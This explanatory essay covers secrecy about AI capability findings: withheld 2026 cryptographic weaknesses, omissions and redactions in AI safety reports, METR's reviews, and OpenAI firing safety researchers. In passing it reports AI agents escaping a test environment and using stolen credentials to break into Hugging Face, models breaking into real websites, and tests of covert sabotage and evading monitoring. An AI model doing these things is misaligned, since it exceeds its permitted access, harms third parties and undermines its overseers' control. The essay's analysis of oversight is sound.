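Whether the NSA used the technique against foreign ciphers in those years is not publicly known, so the gain from keeping it secret is hard to judge. DES users were protected against it all along without knowing it, but ciphers designed elsewhere lacked that protection. Biham and Shamir broke FEAL-8, a Japanese cipher whose designers considered it better than DES in several respects, with about 128 chosen messages. Breaking the 16-round version of Khafre took about 1,500 chosen messages and less than about an hour on a personal computer. Khafre's designer, Merkle, had helped uncover some of the DES rules in 1976 but had not learned from them what attack they were meant to stop.

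Secrecy also prevented outsiders from criticizing the rules. Around 1993 the cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text and does not require the attacker to choose it. Coppersmith acknowledged that a stricter version of one rule would have made DES more resistant to this attack, and said that as far as he could recall, the team had not used it. Open review might have caught the omission, though nobody outside seems to have known of the attack in the 1970s either.

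Flyorov could detect the fission secret while it still mattered, but he learned only the subject of the hidden work. The unusual strength of DES showed exactly which attack IBM had known about, but only to people who had already discovered that attack themselves. It did not show what else IBM knew, and Coppersmith refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether the attack they had found was the strongest one on DES that his team knew of. Similarly, an outsider who rediscovers one of the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies withheld in 2026 still cannot tell how many others there are.

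## The cryptographic weaknesses AI companies found and withheld in 2026

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government but would not publish their methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports that officials and AI companies had been discussing the problem in private since the summer. Most people had no reason to suspect a secret until the announcement, and they still don't know which systems it concerns.

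### The attacks Anthropic published in July

In late July Anthropic had published two other cryptographic discoveries in full. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best known attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a new "post-quantum" standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that approves civilian cryptography. Post-quantum schemes should stay secure even if someone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break most schemes in use today.

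Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw. The model found it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For a small version called HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would have to double the key size to restore the scheme's strength, which would make it much less attractive.

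The other attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES. The version Anthropic studied has ten rounds, but the attack works only on a weakened form with seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but it still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which nobody could arrange.

Nobody was using HAWK or seven-round AES, so publication put no one at risk. Anthropic still told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the government and industry partners, and coordinated an announcement on NIST's public mailing list. It also released code that demonstrates the HAWK attack. The AES result was harder to verify. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was right.

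Anthropic ended its announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model broke a system that people were using. It suggested that universities, government and industry work out an answer together. When the question became practical, the companies took it to the government privately.

### From July to December

Some of the dates below come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and the companies did not confirm them in their joint statement.

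| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | Anthropic publishes its attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES |
| Summer | AI companies and the government reportedly begin private talks about encryption |
| October | Anthropic reportedly pauses its cryptography research |
| November | Google reportedly brings its own almost to a standstill |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes theoretical results on lattices, the mathematical basis of some post-quantum encryption; The Information reports that OpenAI has paused its cryptography research |
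| December 2 | US agencies refer to unnamed discoveries by AI companies |
| By December 5 | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic issue their joint statement |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering formal restrictions |

The companies refused to give exact dates for their discoveries, but the public record narrows down when Anthropic made its own. In July, Anthropic described the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found so far. If that was accurate, the company probably found the weaknesses that alarmed the government after late July and before it paused in October. There is no comparable evidence for OpenAI.

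Accounts of the pause differ. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the Reuters account, in which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, HeadTopics' summary of an article by the German news site heise, describes a narrower request that the two companies leave such research to small teams coordinating closely with the agency.

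The news agency AFP, on the other hand, thought the joint statement showed that the companies were still running tests. Its story, published in Khaleej Times as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), quoted the line that slowing research would not stop adversaries, but the companies had attributed that view to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. They also wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which could describe a general policy or work still under way. Perhaps most of the research stopped while a few people carried on. Anthropic's lattice papers don't show whether research continued, since the company may have finished that work before October.

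### What outsiders learned before the companies spoke

By September, anyone following AI could have guessed that cryptography was at risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) pointed to the famous mathematical problems that models had just solved and warned that the same ability might break public-key encryption, which depends on unproven assumptions. The article was a forecast based on published results, so it couldn't show that a company had already found a weakness.

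The NSA's routine announcements revealed little. Its news page lists new measures for moving to post-quantum cryptography, dated October 1, and questions for suppliers, dated November 4 (NSA, 2026). The NSA had a well-known reason for both, the threat from quantum computers.

The first official acknowledgment came on December 2, in two statements that differed in tone. The NSA told operators of sensitive government networks that the AI discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". In the second statement, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. The agencies did not identify the affected cryptographic systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

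The two statements are compatible, because a threat can be significant without being immediate. But the second does not rule out a danger that is immediate but narrow, or one that is widespread but not immediate. OpenAI and Anthropic ruled out more on December 5, when they wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

Anthropic's lattice results were a plausible but wrong explanation for the warning. They described a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack some post-quantum encryption, the kind the NSA was urging everyone to adopt. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* presented the agencies' statement as following reports of this work. However, a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade,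 Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not name the companies involved. There is no evidence that anyone timed the lattice papers to distract attention, but they could have had that effect if the official had said nothing.

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more direct. According to HeadTopics, he told the Financial Times that "there has been a discovery", and that it was new and valid. HeadTopics' summary calls this another independent confirmation. The remark came from a second government, but it is unclear whether his agency had tested the discovery or relied on what the Americans told it.

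Companies' changes of plan also gave outsiders some evidence of concern. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, reports that American and British authorities aimed to upgrade to post-quantum encryption by the start of 2031. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, had planned to finish in 2029. After the NSA's warning, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, cited "new information" and moved the deadline to 2027, saying he hoped to upgrade most critical systems by the end of March. Bringing such a project forward by two years is expensive, so it is better evidence of real concern than a press release. But Cloudflare sells security services and may gain if its customers hurry too.

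Prince said AI companies had briefed him. Gongora recounts in *Digital security* that when someone on X asked what was affected, Prince told them to assume the worst about two widely used families of encryption. Quantum computers already threatened both, so outsiders could not tell whether he was passing on something from the briefing or repeating the usual advice about what to replace.

### What the companies disclosed on December 5

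OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. Their OpenAI and Anthropic statement is only a few paragraphs long.

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They are in the underlying mathematics of some internet cryptography and have always existed | Which systems have them, how many there are and how serious each one is |
| The discovery | Researchers at the two companies found weaknesses separately, in recent months, while testing unreleased models | The methods, the exact dates, the names of the models and whether both companies found the same weaknesses |
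| Post-quantum cryptography | NIST's standards are unaffected, and Anthropic's lattice papers are unrelated | – |
| The government | The companies reported the weaknesses promptly | When they did so, and whether the NSA asked for a pause |
| Protection of the findings | The companies have restricted access, tightened security and begun strengthening safeguards on their models | Who still has access |
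| Their own systems | They will finish upgrading in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, with critical systems first | Which of those systems depend on the weak cryptography |

The companies published nothing that would let outsiders check these claims later. They could have released a digital fingerprint of each research paper, a short code computed from its text. If they published the paper years afterwards, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text existed in 2026 and had not changed since. That would have preserved a record of who found what, as the physicists tried to do with their withheld papers on fission.

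### Did anyone order the silence?

There seems to be no public report that the government classified the findings, issued a secrecy order or used any other legal instrument to suppress them. Published accounts describe an official request and voluntary restraint.

On June 12 the administration directed Anthropic to limit two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* calls this the first use of export controls on an AI model. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice and no way to check the nationality of so many users, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users noticed at once because they had lost a product, but they would not notice if a company stopped a line of research.

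Classifying the research would also be awkward, because a private company's research doesn't normally belong to the government or fall under its control. The NSA's written assessment of that research does, so the assessment could be classified even if the companies' papers are not.

Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders have few ways to challenge it. Nobody has announced an end date or a procedure for appeals. The Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies, not companies, so a requester could ask only for the government's copies. Officials might withhold those as classified or as confidential business information.

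The restrictions may soon become formal. Hindustan Times' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carried the December 6 Reuters report on the proposals, which the NSA had already shared with AI companies. As Faisal describes them, they would require security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, limit how far commercial users could use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption, and give the NSA a first look at any significant findings. A clearance requirement would suggest that the agency expected some of the work to be classified.

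### Time for defenders

The main argument for withholding the methods is that attackers could use them immediately, while defenders need years to upgrade. Most organizations tell Gongora, who works on post-quantum products, that they accept the threat is real, then ask whether the upgrade could wait a few more years. But Whitehouse told reporters that about 70% of internet traffic in Britain already had post-quantum protection, WSOC-TV reported.

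Secrecy harms defenders less here because they have a replacement ready. A hospital can adopt NIST's post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with its old encryption. But it can't replace everything at once, and without details it may start with the wrong system.

Upgrading will not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. Nobody has said publicly whether the new weaknesses would help them read it. If so, publishing the methods could still cause harm after every organization had upgraded, so the companies would have a reason to stay silent long after that.

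### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

In the same week as the companies' statement, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She reasoned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies' experience supports her, since two rivals separately found weaknesses within months of each other, even if they were not the same ones.

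VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials were more worried that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. This is a good reason to restrict who can see a finding, and it gives some support to a pause, because a weakness that a company hasn't found can't be stolen from it. But if a Chinese laboratory is likely to find the same weakness anyway, a pause mainly deprives defenders of a warning.

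The choice therefore depends on how far behind other laboratories are, which is not publicly known. IBM and the NSA kept the attack that DES resisted out of the open literature for about 16 years, but in 2026 a model took only 60 hours to find a weakness that HAWK's reviewers had missed in two years. Assuming a long lead seems much less safe than it was in the 1970s.

### Judging a risk nobody outside can examine

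Cryptographers normally trust an attack after they have read it and looked for mistakes. They could check the lattice papers this way. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assesses research in the field, concluded that the threat from them was still largely hypothetical, according to CBS News. No outside group can publish a similar assessment of the withheld findings. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, could tell the Wall Street Journal only that such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual".

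The organizations that know the details have interests of their own. AI companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models, but they would suffer if the public panicked. The NSA could use early knowledge of new weaknesses to break into foreign systems before anyone fixed them.

The companies probably did not make up the weaknesses. They are rivals, they reported their findings to an agency with the expertise to check them, and a British official vouched for at least one discovery. Their account of the danger is harder to judge, because an outsider cannot tell whether "not an immediate threat" means that the public has months or decades. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies did not repeat or deny this in their joint statement.

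### Reviews of unreleased models

VandeHei also claimed that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and added that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. His December 6 article appears to be the original source. He did not name the models, give dates or identify his sources.

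Some government intervention was already public. Besides the June order against Anthropic, the White House had asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI then released it in stages. In August an NSA official spoke of "a lot of conversations" with the industry, especially the leading AI developers, but did not say whether any of them had given the agency an unreleased model (Defense One, 2026).

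The claim conflicts with what the White House said in July. *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, from the Greek news site Reporter.gr, says an official told CNBC that the government did not approve or reject releases, and that companies cooperated voluntarily and made the final decisions. Both accounts could be true if companies formally make the decision but give way when the NSA objects. VandeHei may also have been counting the models from June, in which case less is hidden than his wording suggests. Outsiders can't settle this by looking for late releases, because companies also delay models for technical and commercial reasons.

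## What AI developers may leave out of their published safety reports

OpenAI and Anthropic announced the cryptographic weaknesses in a special joint statement, but most dangerous capability findings reach the public through routine safety reports, if at all. Such a finding shows that an AI model can do, or has done, something that could cause serious harm if misused. Safety reports include system cards, which cover one model at its release, and risk reports, which assess the danger from a company's models on a given date. In both, the company chooses the tests, writes up the results and deletes what it does not want to publish.

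### From the test to the public report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, describes how it prepares its risk reports. Staff specialists test the models and draft a report. Colleagues criticize the draft, and the chief executive and another senior officer approve it. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the company publishes a version with deletions.

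A safety report can omit a problem because the company never looked for it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors tested and rated its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider these platforms. After discovering the gap, the company searched the old conversations and found no clear misuse. It disclosed the problem in August and raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

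A company may also have a result and not write it up. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real websites. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered lawmakers' questions about whether these were the only incidents and whether it had told any government body or affected party.

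Other findings go only to officials, as the cryptographic findings did at first. California law has made such confidential reports routine for models that companies use internally.

Unlike these omissions, a redaction usually leaves a mark, so readers know something was withheld. David Pozen calls this a shallow secret. If nobody ran a test, or nobody wrote up its result, the report still looks complete.

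### California's redaction rules

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases such a model. The law does not require a report on a model trained with less computing power, however capable it is.

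The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a developer could probably leave out a finding that its model makes a skilled human hacker much more dangerous.

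Developers may delete text from the published documents when "necessary" to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the "character and justification" of each deletion, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the deleted information for five years, but they do not have to send it to anyone.

Developers often use other companies' confidential information when they build and test models, as Martinez points out in a law review note, and they may have promised by contract not to disclose it. SB 53 lists trade secrets and legal duties as grounds for redaction, but not contractual promises, and it mentions only the developer's own trade secrets.

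Different rules apply to models that a company uses only internally. A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for these models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only officials with a specific need may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. A developer can therefore lawfully report a finding about an unreleased model to the government without making it public. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

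The state also keeps reports of "critical safety incidents" confidential. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature an annual summary with the names removed.

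### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version would have given the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The replacement largely copies California's redaction clause. The law firm Davis Polk writes in its summary that developers must keep the unredacted information, but it doesn't mention giving officials access to it.

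Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a full report on each of their most capable models. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

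| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons for deletions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
| Must the public version describe and justify deletions? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, where possible | No |
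| Who must receive the full version? | Nobody | Apparently nobody | The AI Office, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove |
| How long must the company keep the full information? | Five years | Five years | At least ten years after the model reaches the market |
| Models used only internally | Confidential summaries to the state | Summaries to the Department of Financial Services | No model report until the model reaches the market |

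The two state laws let readers see that something is missing but do not guarantee that any outsider can check what was left out. Under the European code, a regulator sees almost everything, but the public may not know that the company deleted anything.

Unlike the American classification order, none of the three sets a date when secrecy normally ends. An AI company in California may destroy a passage it deleted from a published report after five years, and if it does, the passage stays secret permanently.

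### METR's verdict on five deletions

Anthropic has gone further than the state laws require by letting an outsider read some of its reports in full. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report. METR also interviewed an Anthropic employee to verify many of the company's claims, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong that praised the arrangement.

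In early 2026 METR read a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had deleted five passages from the public version. It labeled four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the deletions from the public version mostly fair. One of the four passages deleted as "intellectual property" contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR thought the "public safety" label should also have mentioned operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the deleted passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. But Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm.

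METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers contained information missing from the report. Anthropic had tested how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that these tests had flaws and that the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. Anthropic had also scanned its training exercises for any that rewarded power-seeking, but the scan failed on 4% of them, which staff then checked by hand. METR published these facts but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them in the report.

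A second review that spring found a more serious problem in a text with no marked deletions. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research. It wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

Five of the 16 survey respondents at first gave answers suggesting that the model might meet the threshold. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model. But private correspondence showed that one of them had never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The other 15 had said only that the chance was below 50%, the lowest answer the survey offered. METR expected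 Anthropic to correct its description.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use also indicated this. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. Looking for redactions would not have revealed this problem, because that section had none.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked both of METR's reviews before publication and could have vetoed them. In the first review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. But Anthropic let METR tell the public that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants Anthropic to be able only to redact future reviews, not veto them.

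### When Anthropic must seek a review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and the deletions prevent readers from judging the overall risk. The company's leaders, its board or the trust decide whether the deletions are that serious. This leaves much of the decision to the people who made the deletions, though the 200 or more employees who see the full text could object.

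Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review. It did not demand one for the August report, in which Anthropic redacted one incident completely. Instead, Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review, which Anthropic published, described the redacted incident as one of the most informative about the models' alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions. The Next Web reported that the review also argued Anthropic could have published a less specific account.

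A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, and the text disclosed this conflict of interest. The text also took only 24 minutes to produce. Still, publishing the criticism showed readers that the missing incident may be important, which a black bar could not have done.

### The government's unpublished red-teaming study

Governments also leave findings unpublished. In October 2024 the US standards agency NIST held a two-day red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its failures, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran it with Humane Intelligence, which specializes in testing AI systems. A few dozen researchers tested Meta's model Llama and products from three smaller companies, and found 139 new ways to bypass the systems' safeguards or otherwise make them misbehave.

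NIST never published the report. In August 2025 Will Knight revealed its contents in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*, a Wired article based partly on interviews with participants. The researchers had also tried using NIST's guidance on AI risks and found some of its categories too poorly defined to use. Alice Qian Zhang, a Carnegie Mellon University doctoral student who took part, said publication would have helped others learn how to apply the guidance.

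People familiar with the matter told Knight that NIST had withheld this report and several other AI documents because it feared clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One source who had worked at NIST compared the atmosphere to the one around research on climate change or cigarettes. NIST did not respond to Knight's questions, so this explanation comes only from anonymous sources. Nobody appears to have classified the report or publicly argued that it was too dangerous to release.

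Security concerns also would not have fully justified withholding the report. Some of the 139 methods might have helped an attacker, but NIST could have deleted those and still published the criticism of its guidance, which posed no such danger. Representatives of the tested companies took part in the exercise and could start fixing their products, but other developers lost the chance to learn from the results.

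The exercise was public, since its organizers had advertised for participants. Anyone who remembered the announcement could have wondered where the results were. But a missing report may be late, and only people with inside knowledge could say that this one was finished and contained 139 findings. A freedom of information request might have failed, because agencies can often withhold drafts under an exemption for internal deliberations.

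### What employees may disclose

Employees can reveal omissions that leave no trace in a published report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

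If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53, so its protection would not cover people like those on Anthropic's testing platforms. The bill also does not protect disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.

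### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

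Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. On October 8, Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, announced that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The Wall Street Journal's sources alleged that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond this but did not specify how, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the AI commentator Zvi.

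The researchers rejected this account. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that the company put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak believed the real reason was months of internal warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

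Balesni said that OpenAI claimed in the exit call to have lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety groups, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged it to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

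Outsiders cannot check the accusation without seeing what the researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed, and OpenAI has not published those details. It may have good reasons not to, since they could reveal the same sensitive information or expose the company to a lawsuit.

California's law would probably not protect the researchers for giving information to METR. It might protect Korbak for the internal warnings if Korbak had reasonable cause for them and gave them to someone with authority to act. In that case, if Korbak could show that the warnings had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to justify it in court.

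The dispute could deter other employees even if OpenAI was right. An outside investigation depends on staff who can explain the company's records, and they will be cautious if they don't know which explanations might get them fired. A written list of what evaluators may see would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

### Separating safety from self-interest

An attacker can learn from a detailed finding which model to use, what it can help with and how to get past its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone planning a biological attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors and used a model with the filters off. Publishing this while the gap was open would have been reckless. By August, disclosure could help other developers check for the same mistake. Once published, such details are as hard to withdraw as the germ-weapon reports that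 the US government had sold.

This argument supports leaving out the method and delaying publication until a company has fixed the problem. It is a much weaker reason for hiding that the problem existed.

Companies also have commercial reasons to hide bad results, which can put off customers, attract lawsuits and bring stricter regulation. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged removing material that could increase misuse, as well as commercially sensitive material that it thought would benefit the public too little to justify publishing. Most of the deletions that METR examined in the Opus 4.6 report were made for commercial reasons.

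Candor can put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's August disclosures brought it critical headlines, while The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the report reflected well on Anthropic, provided that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also welcomed the risk reports but cautioned that they still relied largely on self-reporting.

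SB 53 allows companies to withhold information for either reason, but they must say which one applies. That helps only if someone who has read the deleted text can check the stated reason, as METR did when it found a passage wrongly marked as intellectual property. Unlike the executive order on classification, SB 53 does not explicitly forbid secrecy to avoid embarrassment, but a company could hardly call a deletion "necessary" to protect a trade secret if its only purpose was to hide a bad result.

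Unmarked omissions fall under a different rule, SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publishes five reassuring test results and leaves out an alarming sixth might break this rule. But only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just large enough to face it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

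The attorney general would also need to know that the sixth test took place. The duty to keep information for five years covers what a company deletes from a published document, but not a result it never included.

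## Methods of detecting a hidden restriction, compared

Historians needed a clue before they could ask about missing records, as an attorney general would when looking for an unreported AI test. The methods that provided these clues differ in whether they reveal that a restriction exists, who imposed it and under what rule, or how much it covers.

| Method | What it needs | What it reveals | How it misleads | Use on AI developers |
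|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old copies | A copy or citation from before the closure | Existence, and extent for the items copied | People copy what interests them, so the losses they notice may not be typical | Little, because most findings were never public |
| Catalogue entries | A list that survives the closure, or saved copies of it | Existence and extent, sometimes authority | A closed file can appear as "in use", or its entry can vanish too | None for test results, because developers publish no catalogue of them |
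| Differing redactions | Two versions of the same text | Existence and extent of the new deletions | Passages missing from both versions stay hidden | Some, by comparing reports on successive models |
| Records of the withdrawal process | A freedom of information request, a leak or published minutes | Authority and extent | Officials may count only some kinds of withdrawal, or count badly | Little, because freedom of information laws cover agencies, not companies |
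| Silence | A subject on which people normally publish | Existence, and roughly the subject | War, delay or lost interest can also stop publication | Some, but companies also stay silent for commercial reasons |
| Rediscovery | The skill to find the secret independently | Existence and part of the contents | It does not show what else the other side knows | Good for released models, poor for internal ones |
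| Insiders | Someone willing to take the risk | Any of the three | An insider may know only part of the story or have a grievance | Good, but legal protection is narrow |
| Auditors with full access | Legal power or the organization's consent | All three | The organization may supply the standards, the evidence or the sample | Good, if the company agrees |

The low-effort methods and the thorough ones depend on each other. Matthew Aid's photocopies exposed only 11 withdrawals at the US National Archives, but they prompted the audit that found at least 25,315.

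With AI developers, outsiders rarely get the first clue. They can compare a company's reports on successive models and look for a test that has disappeared, but the reason may be innocent. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's new model had become too good for most of the company's existing security tests, so they had it look for unknown flaws in real software. A reader who noticed only that the old scores were missing might have suspected a cover-up.

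### Comparing redactions by computer

Historians used to be able to compare redactions only if they remembered seeing another copy of the same document. Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, told Columbia Magazine that researchers can learn "a tremendous amount" by collecting differently redacted versions of a document. His group, History Lab (2025), has put more than five million declassified records into an archive that anyone can search with an AI assistant.

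Foreign intelligence services can use the same technique. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, warned that they could train a language model on pairs of redacted and complete documents, then ask it to guess what other redactions hide. The black box over redacted text also shows its length, sometimes to the exact number of characters. Klein thought many of the guesses might be wrong, but that a human analyst could discard those and follow up the rest.

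Klein, a former chairman of the US government's privacy oversight board, suggested that agencies consider a Canadian practice for new documents. Officials there replace a secret passage with a short description in brackets, such as "[*specific activity*]", which conceals the length of the original. Readers no longer see the original page with gaps in it, so they have to trust whoever wrote the description. Klein rejected a drastic cut in releases because it would damage public trust too much, but agencies might still be tempted to release far less if computers become good at guessing redacted text.

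### How many records could be missing?

A historian who checks a sample of records and finds them all present can calculate what share of the full set could still be missing. This calculation and the next two use invented numbers.

Suppose a historian picks 300 records at random from an old list, and all 300 are still available. If 1% of the records were missing, the chance of finding all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The historian can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% are missing.

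If none of n sampled records is missing, the 95% upper limit on the missing share, p, is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. With smaller samples the rule gives too high a limit, such as 30% for ten records, when the exact answer is about 26%.

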